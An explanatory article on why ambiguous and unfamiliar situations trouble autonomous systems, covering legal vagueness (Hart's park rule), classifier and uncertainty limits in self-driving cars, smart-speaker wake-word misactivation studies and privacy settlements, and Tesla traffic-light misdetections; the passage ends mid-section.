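# Ambiguity in real-world settings as a problem for autonomous systems, from voice assistants to self-driving cars

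## Why unclear and unfamiliar situations are hard for machines

An autonomous system, such as a voice assistant, household robot or self-driving car, takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without a person directing each step. Makers of these systems usually gather examples of the situations they expect, design and train the system around those examples, test it on similar ones, and then put it to work in homes and streets. Homes and streets are open-world settings, meaning they can contain objects, events and rules that were absent from the system's design and training.

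A moving van stands half on the pavement of a narrow two-way street with its hazard lights on. Two people are carrying a sofa upside down over their heads, so that only their legs are visible from the front. A third mover stands in the road, looks towards an approaching car and waves an arm. A solid line runs down the middle of the street, and the car can get past only by crossing it. Most drivers understand the situation within a second or so. They slow down, check for oncoming traffic and go round. They have probably never seen this exact scene, but they can work out what to do because they know what moving house involves. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, has to arrive at the same behaviour from sensor readings, learned patterns and programmed rules.

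### Four difficulties in one street

The scene holds four different problems, and a cure for one of them does little for the others.

The car should pass the movers at a safe distance, but "safe distance" is vague, meaning that it has no sharp boundary. Two metres at walking pace is clearly enough and ten centimetres at 50 km/h clearly is not, but no particular centimetre in between marks the change. *Law and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the problem with tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never turns a sound tyre into a bald one. If that step is repeated often enough, it follows that no tyre ever goes bald, so nobody can break a rule against careless driving by driving on bald tyres. This conclusion is absurd, yet it is hard to say which molecule made the difference. Better sensors do not solve the problem, because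 a laser scanner can measure the gap beside the sofa to the centimetre without settling whether the gap is safe. Software usually needs a number anyway, so an engineer has to choose between, say, 0.9 and 1.0 metre, even though the meaning of "safe distance" does not determine which is right.

The waving arm is a case of ambiguity, in which one sound, object or instruction has two or more distinct readings. The mover may be inviting the car past, telling it to stop, or greeting a neighbour on the far pavement. These readings are discrete, unlike distances, and a compromise between them, such as creeping forward, may be worse than acting on any one of them. The mover meant something by the wave, whereas no such fact settles what distance is safe. The mover's gaze, the angle of the palm or a second wave can reveal the intended meaning.

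The sofa case is difficult because it is unfamiliar. The scene is clear to a person, who sees two people and a piece of furniture, but the training examples may have lacked that combination, and more examples would help.

A car stuck behind a parked van on a road with a solid line faces a norm conflict, in which two valid rules require incompatible actions. One rule forbids crossing the line, and another forbids obstructing traffic, which the car does if it waits behind the van for half an hour. The conflict remains even if the system recognises every object in the street perfectly. Lawmakers often add an exception for obstructions, but then someone has to judge whether a van whose driver will be back in two minutes is an obstruction.

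### No vehicles in the park

The best-known example of that last problem comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs "a core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with it at all, and that around this core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. A judge cannot settle these debatable cases by logic alone, because the judge must decide whether the thing counts as a vehicle before deducing what follows from the rule.

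One obvious fix is to define "vehicle". Hart tried defining it as anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. That definition bans a child's electric toy car and allows bicycles, regardless of the rule's purpose. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart called the underlying problem the open texture of rules and argued that better drafting cannot remove it. Guidelines for interpretation reduce the doubt, but they are also rules written in general words and need interpreting themselves. Hart found two handicaps deeper than the problem of language. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and as a result their own aims are unsettled. Whoever banned vehicles had decided that quiet mattered more than motor traffic, but not whether it mattered more than children's pleasure in electric toy cars, because that question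 had not come up. Open texture therefore combines vagueness with novelty, since new cases keep arising that a rule's wording does not clearly cover.

Even the core may be less secure than Hart supposed. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller replied that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself (recounted in Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). His counterexample was a working Second World War truck that some citizens want to set up in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the ban was aimed at it. If Fuller is right, people rely on a rule's purpose even in easy cases, and they overlook this only because the purpose agrees with the words.

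*Law and Language* describes a real version of the puzzle that came before English courts in 1951. Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor, at a time when it was an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court reversed their decision and held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the relevant Act, which existed partly to protect road surfaces. The same coop might not have counted as a vehicle under a tax on vehicles. A driving system that labels an object a "vehicle" once, and then applies that label in every rule containing the word, skips the question on which the two courts disagreed, which was whether the object counted as a vehicle for the purposes of a particular rule.

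Ordinary people disagree as well. In *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, Luu analysed the answers to an online game by David Turner that asks players about a series of park cases. The 36,902 players produced 9,432 different sets of answers, and only 11.7% of players gave the most common set. The second and third most common sets differed only over a disused wartime tank that forms part of a memorial. Players may still agree widely on most individual cases. If twenty questions each had a 90% majority and the answers were independent, only about 12% of players would side with the majority every time. But the results do undermine the belief, which Luu found common among commenters, that one's own full list of answers is the obvious one.

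Rules are still useful despite being indeterminate. Hart complained that legal theorists tend to either ignore this indeterminacy or exaggerate it. A fixed rule can settle which side of the road to drive on, because people want the same thing from that rule in almost every circumstance. The situations that demand care towards other people vary too much to list in advance, so the law sets a standard, such as reasonable care, and leaves drivers to apply it, though a court may correct them afterwards. Road law uses both rules and standards, so anyone who automates driving has to automate the application of both.

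### What a classifier learns

Before a machine can apply a rule, it has to identify what is there. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that assigns an input such as an image to a category. Engineers collect many images, people label each one, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs match the labels more often. The classifier learns "cyclist" from these examples, without a written definition. Hart also discussed teaching by example. A father bares his head on entering a church and tells his son to do likewise, and the son must work out whether the left hand, the speed or the place where the hat goes is part of the lesson. A child settles this with common sense about what adults care about, but a classifier uses whatever regularities reduce its errors on the training images, and these may not be the ones the labellers had in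 mind. If every cyclist in those images wears a helmet, the classifier may rely heavily on helmets to recognise cyclists.

Engineers test the model on labelled images that they kept out of training. If it gets 2% of 10,000 such images wrong, its true error rate probably lies between 1.7% and 2.3%. This estimate holds only if future images come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test images. It is an average over familiar kinds of images and does not measure how often the model will be wrong on other kinds.

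A model's accuracy in testing can differ greatly from its accuracy in use if the conditions differ. A model that is right 99% of the time by day and 60% of the time at dusk would score 98.2% on a test set in which 2% of the images show dusk. On a winter route where half the driving happens at dusk, the same model's accuracy would fall to 79.5%. Researchers call such a change distribution shift. Sometimes the mix of inputs changes, as in this example. In other cases the inputs look the same but require a different response, as when road workers lay temporary lane markings and leave the old ones visible, though cars should no longer follow them. A company can reduce the problem by confining a system to an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which it designed the system, but circumstances still change within those limits.

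### Three classes and a sofa

Distribution shift can give a classifier an input that fits none of its categories. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) describes the standard setup, closed-set recognition, in which every training image is labeled with one of a fixed set of known classes, every test image belongs to one of those classes, and the model returns a probability for each. A closed-set classifier must therefore assign every input to one of the known classes, which don't include "something else" unless the designers add it.

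The probabilities usually come from a formula called softmax. The network computes a score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the total, so that they add up to one. Suppose the movers have put the sofa down in the lane, and the classifier has three known classes.

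| Known class | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2 | 7.39 | 84% |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 1.00 | 11% |
| Cyclist | −1 | 0.37 | 4% |

The third column adds up to 8.76, and 7.39 divided by 8.76 gives the 84%. This figure measures how far "vehicle" outscores the other two classes, given that the answer must be one of the three, though it could be mistaken for fair confidence that the sofa is a vehicle. Subtracting ten from every score, to give −8, −10 and −11, leaves the probabilities unchanged because the change cancels out in the division. So even if low scores for all three classes were a sign that the object fitted none of them well, the softmax probabilities would not show it.

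*Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) traced the problem to how researchers had framed recognition, as choosing the likeliest class from a closed set. It proposed that a system should first label a novel input as unknown, then add the new category to those it can recognise. The first step has proved hard enough that detecting unfamiliar objects is now a research field of its own. *Open-Set Recognition* reports that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to be better at telling known from unknown, although one might expect them to be worse because they fit the known classes too closely. Ordinary progress therefore helps, but the arithmetic above still applies, and a correlation across models does not guarantee that a system will flag a particular unfamiliar object, such as a sofa. Newer models that describe a scene in free text are not limited to a short list of classes.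 Their training material is far broader but still incomplete, and a system can act on a fluent but wrong description as easily as on a wrong label.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

It would help if a machine could at least detect when it was unsure, and why. Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the situation itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Machine Learning* (2025), a survey comparing how physicists and computer scientists use these terms, gives the usual test: more information could reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. The sofa is mostly an epistemic problem, which a few hundred labelled pictures of furniture in the road might largely solve. A mover at the kerb with one foot in the street, who has not yet decided whether to cross, is a largely aleatoric problem. A million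 pictures of people at kerbs might show that half of them step out, but not whether this one will.

A popular way to measure the two parts is to compare several models trained on the same data. If two models both give a 50% probability that the mover will cross, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, their average is also 50%, but all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement and counts as epistemic. The general formula uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, which equals one bit for an even chance and zero for certainty. It subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits when both models give 50%, and 1 − 0 = 1 bit when one gives 100% and the other 0%.

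Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that this split conflates several different quantities. We want to know how much the uncertainty would shrink with unlimited new data, but the formula only estimates that, sometimes very badly. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and proves that even correctly incentivised training destroys the signal that disagreement within a group of models is meant to give. For the sofa, five networks trained on the same three classes may all return about 84% "vehicle". Their disagreement is then nearly zero, so the measure shows almost no epistemic uncertainty about an object that none of them has a category for.

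The word "irreducible" can also mislead, because where an uncertainty comes from and whether anything can reduce it are separate questions, a point that *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* credits to earlier work. No training set will settle what the undecided mover is going to do, but waiting two seconds probably will, and a car can often get more information by slowing down.

The right action under uncertainty depends on the stakes, so Bickford Smith and colleagues start from the decision to be made and the loss attached to each outcome. Suppose a dark shape in the lane has a 95% chance of being a plastic bag and a 5% chance of being a rock. Braking unnecessarily carries a loss of 1, and hitting a rock carries a loss of 100. Driving on then has an expected loss of 5, so the car should brake, even though the shape is very likely a bag. If the probabilities are wrong, the same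 calculation can lead to the wrong decision with no sign of error. A model trained on very few examples of rocks might put the chance of a rock at 0.1%, which lowers the expected loss of driving on to 0.1. Driving on is then the best choice given the model's probabilities, but if the shape is a rock, the car will hit it.

### From sensors to steering

The damage these errors do depends on where they enter the system. Engineers commonly describe an ADS as three stages that repeat many times a second. The perception stage combines data from cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of the objects around the car, each with a position, size, speed and usually a type. The prediction stage estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, typically as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planning stage scores possible paths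 for the car on collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, then picks one. The controls turn that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

In the moving-day example, if perception classifies the sofa on the movers' shoulders as a vehicle and passes on only the top label, the later stages never receive the remaining 16% of the probability. Prediction then applies what it has learned about vehicles, which travel forwards along lanes and do not shuffle sideways at walking pace. Planning receives a confident forecast and may choose a path through the space the movers are about to step into. An investigator who looked only at the car's final path might blame the planner, although every stage after perception worked as designed.

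A system can also fail after detecting the waving arm correctly. It may misjudge what the mover wants, or it may understand the gesture but stay stopped behind the van because its planner never allows it to cross a solid line. Stopping is not always safe, for instance just beyond a blind bend. The judges in the chicken-coop case could take their time over the word "vehicle", but the planner has to decide at once because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second.

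Some newer systems replace part or all of this chain with a single neural network trained to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. This network doesn't have to reduce the scene to a short list of labels between stages, so it may lose less information. However, its failures are harder to locate, since there may be no intermediate record showing whether it misclassified the sofa as a vehicle or classified it correctly and planned badly.

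## Voice assistants that respond when nobody called them

A smart speaker has a far simpler decision to make than a self-driving car. It has to determine whether somebody has said its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", which is the signal to start sending sound to the company's servers. In a false rejection, it ignores a person who called it. In a false acceptance, it responds to a sound it should have ignored. When a voice assistant wakes without anybody having spoken its wake word to it, this is called a misactivation, and the usual harm is that it sends part of a private conversation to the company.

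### How a speaker detects its wake word

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo to see how it detects its wake word. The microphone runs all the time, and a small neural network on the device continually scores how closely the latest short window of sound resembles the wake word. The network for the word "Computer" is less than 2 MB, yet wake-word detection uses about half of the processor's time. Full speech recognition would have been too demanding for the device.

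The score lies between 0 and 1. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counts as a near miss, so no light comes on and no audio leaves the device. Above 0.57, the Echo accepts the sound as its wake word, turns on its light and starts streaming to Amazon, sending audio from about half a second before the supposed wake word onward. A larger model on Amazon's servers then checks the sound. If it finds no wake word, the server signals the Echo to stop streaming, and the light goes off after a second or two. If it does find one, Amazon's software transcribes the speech that follows and prepares an answer. A misactivation that gets this far can easily send ten or more seconds of conversation. Apple, Google and Microsoft also ran a second check on their servers.

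The detector on the device sorts sounds into "wake word" and "everything else", so it can reject an input, unlike the closed-set classifier that had to label a sofa as a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. But its training examples of "everything else" came from a finite set of recordings, and an unfamiliar phrase can still score high as the wake word.

The threshold of 0.57 is a compromise, because with any given model, fewer false rejections mean more false acceptances. Suppose a person with a cold says "Alexa" from the far end of the kitchen and scores 0.50, while a television character says "a lesson" and scores 0.55. (I invented both scores.) At 0.57 the Echo ignores both, and any threshold low enough to accept the person also accepts the television. The Echo lowers its threshold to 0.43 while it is playing music or carrying a call, presumably because the other sound masks part of the user's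 voice. This makes it easier to interrupt a song, but also easier for the wrong sound to wake the device. A better model can push the scores of real and mistaken wake words further apart.

Google lets its customers make part of this choice. In September 2019 the company promised a sensitivity setting to reduce unintended activations (Fortune, 2019), and it released the setting the following April.

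### Rare errors and many chances

A wake-word detector checks so many windows of sound that even a very low error rate can produce several false wakes a day. Suppose it scores ten windows a second and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falsely accepting each one. An hour contains 36,000 windows, so the detector would average 0.36 false wakes an hour, or about six in 16 waking hours. A household that makes five real requests a day would then have more false wakes than requests.

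The table compares that detector at its original threshold and at two stricter ones. The error rates are illustrative, and the household still makes five requests a day.

| Threshold | False acceptances per window | False rejections per request | False wakes a day | Missed requests a day | Share of wakes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 5.8 | 0.1 | 46% |
| Medium | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 89% |
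| High | 1 in 10 million | 30% | 0.06 | 1.5 | 98% |

At the high threshold, a false wake happens about once every 17 days, but somebody has to repeat a request on most days. Owners notice a missed request immediately but may never notice a false wake if nobody is looking at the light, so complaints probably lead manufacturers to set a lower threshold than they would if privacy were their only concern.

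The calculation somewhat overestimates how often a device wakes by mistake. Windows overlap, so one misheard phrase can cause several false acceptances but only one wake, and a silent room produces hardly any false acceptances.

### Netflix in a cabinet

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often smart speakers misactivate. They put seven speakers in a cabinet insulated from outside noise and played them 134 hours of Netflix programmes, containing just over a million words, from 12 series including *The West Wing*, *Narcos* and *Riverdale*. The speakers were four Amazon Echo Dots, a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's assistant Cortana. The team played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where the Invoke was not on sale, for a total of 536 hours. They used a camera to detect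 the lights that come on when a speaker wakes, then searched the subtitles around each activation and counted a misactivation if the wake word was missing.

The highest rate was 0.95 misactivations an hour, from a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*, its worst programme. A third-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Alexa" did not exceed 0.18 an hour on any programme. Across all the programmes in the American tests, the Invoke misactivated at 54 different points, the older Echo Dot with "Echo" at 53 and the HomePod at 51. Each point counts once, even if the device misactivated there in both rounds, so the Invoke's average was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4 an hour, close to the rate of the low-threshold detector in the table.

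Most misactivations were short. Half of the HomePod's ended within about four seconds, but a quarter lasted at least seven seconds and a tenth lasted at least ten. Ten seconds is enough for 25 words at the pace of dialogue in *The Office*, 150 words a minute. On the Amazon and Google speakers, more than 96% of misactivations appeared both on camera and in the companies' logs of stored recordings, so the speaker's light is a good sign that a recording exists.

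Dubois and colleagues then replayed the passages that had caused misactivations ten more times to nearly all the devices. Most misactivations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the playings. The Google Home Mini was the most consistent, but only about a fifth of its misactivations recurred in more than three quarters of the playings. One likely reason is that these sounds score close to the threshold. The loudspeaker, air and microphone add slightly different noise each time, so a phrase that scores 0.56 in one playing may score 0.58 in the next. When the researchers read some of the subtitles aloud, the speakers often did not respond.

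This unpredictability makes it hard to fix the problem phrase by phrase. Amazon keeps a list of acoustic fingerprints, compact descriptions of recordings such as its own advertisements, so that an Echo can ignore them. A first-generation Echo stores 50, and Amazon's servers hold more. The method works for an advertisement that plays identically in many homes, but live conversation can't be fingerprinted in advance.

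### Searching for sound-alikes

Schönherr and colleagues tested a wider range of devices, 11 speakers from eight manufacturers, and taped light sensors over the indicator lamps to detect activations. They played 24-hour samples of television, news, people reading aloud and recorded dinner parties, each sample twice. Whenever a speaker activated, they replayed the surrounding ten seconds ten times to confirm the trigger, and two reviewers checked that the audio contained neither the wake word nor a closely related word such as "computerized".

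The English-language material totaled 13 days. The table gives the accidental triggers for each English wake word, with an example from the paper or from the project page where Schönherr and colleagues collected some of the confusions.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 100 | "a lesson" |
| Computer | 80 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 67 | "and the zone" |
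| Echo | 43 | "tobacco" |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 9 | "a city" |

Six hours of environmental noise without speech or music woke none of the devices. The two exceptions came from the television material, where a ringing phone woke the "Amazon" speaker and a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke the "Alexa" speaker.

About half of the accidental triggers also passed the server check, though the share varied with the wake word. Microsoft's server accepted only 8 of 197 triggers for Cortana, so the speaker that woke most often seldom treated what followed as a request. The researchers had to infer this from the speaker's light, counting a trigger as accepted if the light stayed on for more than two seconds. On the Echo at least, the server can reject a sound only after receiving it, so even a trigger that fails the second check sends a second or two of the household's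 audio to the server.

The team also wanted to predict triggers instead of waiting for them to turn up. They wrote each word as a sequence of phones, the smallest units of speech sound, and measured how many changes separated it from the wake word:

distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of phones that have to be substituted, deleted and inserted; s, d and i are the weights for these changes; and N is the number of phones in the wake word. "Computer" has eight phones, and "commuter" lacks only the P. With every weight set to 1, the distance is 1/8, or 0.125.

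To find better weights, the researchers had a speech synthesiser read 50,000 English words in ten voices and recorded which ones activated a smart speaker. They also gave individual speech sounds their own weights, since swapping one vowel for another should matter less than swapping a vowel for a consonant. The best overall weights were 1.46 for a substitution, 1.30 for a deletion and 0.24 for an insertion. Extra sounds therefore do little to prevent activation, as long as most of the wake word's own sounds are there in the right order. With the new weights, 32 of the 100 words ranked nearest to "Computer" activated the speaker, compared with 17 when all changes counted equally. In transcripts of the dinner parties, the method found "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri".

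Similar sound only partly explains accidental triggers. "Peter" also woke the "Computer" speaker, although the two words are five changes apart, a distance of 0.625. The team used only 255 of the 826 triggers in the synthesised word list to tune the distance measure, because the rest did not fit it well enough. The total number of triggers is also uncertain. The preprint came with a dataset of more than 1,000, whereas the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), describes one of more than 350 verified triggers. "Hundreds", the term used in both abstracts, is probably the safest summary.

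Schönherr and colleagues recommended two-word wake phrases, because adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort and makes accidental matches rarer. Apple did the opposite in 2023, when it let people wake Siri on many devices without saying "Hey".

### What television cannot show about homes

The two studies got very different results for the HomePod. Dubois and colleagues counted 51 misactivations, among the worst results in their test, while Schönherr and colleagues counted 9, the best result among the English-language speakers. Part of the gap may come from the counting method, since Schönherr and colleagues dropped any trigger that did not recur in ten replays, and many misactivations do not recur. The studies also used different programmes and software versions. Given such a gap, a ranking of devices from one test of this kind is not very reliable.

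Television is useful test material because it offers hundreds of voices, searchable subtitles and exactly the same words for every device. Tests with it can show that misactivations happen, which sounds cause them and roughly how long they last. They are a poor guide to how often misactivations happen in a kitchen, where talk comes in bursts between hours of near silence, people interrupt one another across a room, and nobody speaks as clearly as an actor. Dubois and colleagues found that unclear speech, heavy accents and Spanish dialogue in *Narcos* seemed to cause more misactivations. Households whose speech differs most from the detector's training data may therefore have more of them than the averages suggest.

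Recordings of dinner parties in real homes give some idea of how much accidental triggers depend on the audio. Cortana averaged 19 per 24 hours of television but had one in 24 hours of dinner parties. Google's speaker had three in 120 hours of television and seven in the same 24 hours of dinner parties. The counts are small, but Cortana triggered more often than Google's speaker during television and less often during the dinner parties.

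A leak in 2019 provided direct evidence from homes. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS obtained more than a thousand clips that Google Assistant had recorded in Belgium and the Netherlands. Its report, *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, found that 153 of them were conversations that Google should never have recorded, because nobody had clearly said "Okay Google". They included bedroom conversations, family rows and professional phone calls. Google confirmed the leak and acknowledged that its assistant was liable to such "false accepts", according to Rappler. Google's *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* explained that language experts transcribe a small set of queries to improve the company's speech technology. The leak proves that people heard accidental recordings, but the share of such clips, about 15%, can't be read as an hourly rate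 of misactivation because it also depends on how many real requests users made and how Google picked the clips.

### The Portland recording

In May 2018 the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, had recorded a couple talking at home and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees. The employee phoned and told them to unplug their devices. The couple did not believe it until the employee mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors.

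Amazon explained the incident as a chain of misinterpretations. The Echo woke when a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa", then interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched the next stretch of conversation to a name in the couple's contact list. It then asked the couple to confirm the name and interpreted more background talk as "right". The wife told KIRO 7 that the Echo had been beside her and that she had heard no such questions.

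Amazon called the chain unlikely, and in any one home it surely was. But suppose that every Alexa device has one false wake a day, and that each of the three later errors independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A false wake then leads to a sent recording one time in a billion. Amazon reported in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa, and at that scale a recording would be sent about every ten days. The errors are probably not independent, because the same conversation keeps supplying speech, and software that is waiting for a name may pick the nearest contact, much as a closed-set classifier picks the nearest class. Asking a person to confirm is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the person hears the question and the speech taken as a reply was meant as one.

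Amazon's account describes no test of whether the couple were talking to the device. At each step the software matched sound to words. Even perfect detection of the wake word would not show whether somebody was addressing the device, since a newsreader can say "Amazon" clearly while talking to the audience. Schönherr and colleagues counted 62 such uses of the word in their American newscasts, 49 about the company and 13 about the rainforest fires of 2019, compared with 12 accidental triggers for "Amazon" in the same broadcasts. Both studies left cases like these out of their totals because the wake word had actually been spoken, although for a family watching the news the effect is the same as a misactivation by "and the zone".

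The Netflix programmes contained the word "computer" 60 times, but it woke the Echo Dots only 12 times. Dubois and colleagues inferred that Amazon was already trying to ignore wake words spoken out of context. Ordinary failures to recognise the word would produce the same result, so the finding is suggestive at best.

### Recognising speech meant for the machine

Engineers call the second problem device-directed speech detection. The program estimates the probability that the speaker was addressing the device. It can use the words, since "turn it down" is more likely to be a command than "she turned it down", and the sound, since people often talk to machines more distinctly than to each other. It can also use the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript, which tends to be high for a short command from someone nearby and low for half a conversation across the room.

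In 2018 Sri Harish Mallidi and colleagues at Amazon published a classifier that combined these clues. They measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The rate was 20.1% using the words alone, 10.9% using the sound alone, 9.3% using the recogniser's internal signals alone and 5.2% using all three. The words were probably the weakest clue because people can say the same sentence, such as "what time is it", to a device or to another person.

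An error rate near 5% would be far too high for a device that listened all day without a wake word. If the members of a household addressed 1,000 remarks to each other, it would respond to about 50 of them. The same classifier is much more useful just after a real request, when speech is far more likely to be meant for the device. Suppose the microphone stays open for a few seconds after each of five daily requests, and it picks up a genuine follow-up after one and family talk after the other four. On average, the device would accept 0.95 genuine follow-ups and 0.2 false ones a day.

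Since 2018 Amazon and Google have offered optional modes that keep the microphone open for roughly five to eight seconds after an answer, so that a person can ask a follow-up such as "and tomorrow?" without repeating the wake word. Newer assistants based on large language models make it normal to talk this way. Alexa+, which Amazon introduced in February 2025 and opened to everyone in the United States a year later, lets users carry on a conversation without repeating "Alexa". In October 2025 Google began replacing Assistant on its home speakers with Gemini, whose Live mode starts with "Hey Google, let's chat" and needs no wake phrase after that.

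Researchers have also used language models to judge whether follow-up speech is meant for the device. Ognjen Rudovic and colleagues at Apple reported in 2024 that a model given the user's first request as well as the follow-up produced 20–40% fewer false alarms than one given the follow-up alone, with false rejections held at 10%. After "what's the weather in Leeds", for example, "and on Sunday?" makes sense as a request, while "did you feed the cat" probably does not. In 2025 Dominik Wagner, working with researchers at Apple, described SELMA, a single model that uses audio and text to handle wake-word detection, device-directed speech detection and transcription. Compared with separate models for each task, it cut the equal error rate by 64% for wake words but only 22% for device-directed speech, so detecting who is being addressed seems to be improving more slowly than detecting the wake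 word.

Follow-up listening also makes a false wake more serious. If "a lesson" opens a conversation instead of a single request, the microphone may stay open for longer, and the assistant may reply to the family's next remarks. Dubois and colleagues had suggested moving the stricter server check into the speaker, so that rejected recordings would never leave the house. In March 2025, however, Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of a few Echo models keep their voice recordings on the device, citing the demands of generative AI features that run on its servers.

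### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Press reports in summer 2019 that contractors were listening to recordings led to lawsuits against Apple and Google. Apple said in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) that reviewers had been checking less than 0.2% of Siri requests, partly to judge whether the user had intended to wake Siri. It apologised for not "fully living up to our high ideals". Apple stopped keeping audio by default, allowed only its own employees to review recordings, and only those from users who opted in, and promised to work to delete any recording found to have been triggered by accident.

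Apple's apology was about how it handled recordings. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the company agreed to pay $95 million while denying all wrongdoing and liability. It also agreed to confirm that it had permanently deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019. Days later, in *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025), Apple said that it had never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles. A judge gave final approval to the settlement in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025). Claimants had to state under oath that Siri had activated unintentionally during a private conversation. They received about $8.02 per device, up to $40.10 for five, according to 9to5Mac.

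Google's case took a year longer. A federal judge approved a $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026). About 1.49 million people had filed claims. Buyers of Google devices could expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations the assistant had recorded by mistake about $2 to $10. The lawyers' fees came to about $22.7 million. The payments differed partly because the court had earlier allowed the buyers to sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition, but had refused to certify a class of people with mistaken recordings.

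Google acknowledged in 2019 that false accepts happen, but it denied every allegation in the lawsuit, including that it had collected and used the recordings unlawfully. The court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* states that the judge did not decide who was right. Neither case therefore established whether a misactivation breaks the law.

The settlements also defined the error differently. The Google notice defines a false accept as a recording that a device sends because it detected the wake phrase "although a Hot Word was not spoken". *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), the order approving the Siri settlement, defines the class as people whose private communications Apple obtained through "an unintended Siri activation". If a television character says "Hey Siri" and wakes a viewer's iPhone, the activation is plainly unintended. But a recording triggered by a character saying "Hey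 Google" is not a false accept under the notice's wording, because somebody spoke the hot word.

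## Traffic lights on a truck, the moon and a towed pickup

A traffic light can be real and have nothing to do with the road it appears on, just as a newsreader can say "Amazon" without addressing a smart speaker. In June 2021 the owner of a Tesla Model 3 posted a video of the car's dashboard screen, which draws the objects that the software detects. The car was travelling at about 80 mph behind a truck. On the screen, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch*, a constant stream of traffic lights flew out of the back of the truck and over the Tesla. The owner's follow-up video showed that the truck was carrying deactivated traffic lights, as Futurism reported in *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*

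### What the videos show

In early 2020, Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control as a beta feature that owners had to switch on. It slows the car for signals and works with the company's driver-assistance software, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD in a privately owned car is not an automated driving system (ADS), because the driver must watch the road and remains responsible throughout.

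*Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (Business Insider, 2021) describes several of the feature's mistakes. Soon after the launch, a car on a 40-mph road began to slow for a Burger King sign as if it were a stop sign, then carried on. Tesla fixed that error in a later update. In April 2021, another owner noticed that his car always stopped at the same spot in the middle of a road, where a billboard showed a picture of a stop sign.

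The moon video followed in July. Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021) describes how a yellow traffic light appears on the car's screen, seems to come closer and pass, and then another one appears. The moon was low and unusually yellow that night. The driver's post, preserved in the AI Incident Database under *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*, said the car "wanted to keep slowing down". Another owner replied with a video of the same error.

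These videos are good evidence that the errors happened on public roads. The billboard case is the most informative because the car repeatedly stopped at the same place. The truck video shows what the software drew on the screen, but reports of it mention no braking, and the car's planning software may give little weight to an object displayed there. The videos can't show how often the errors occurred, because owners post strange drives and not ordinary ones, and nobody counted how often Teslas drove towards a yellow moon without slowing.

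### Appearance and function

A detector recognises a traffic light by its appearance, but whether the light applies to a particular car depends on where the light stands, which lane it faces and whether it is in service. Most of this information lies outside the part of the image that shows the light.

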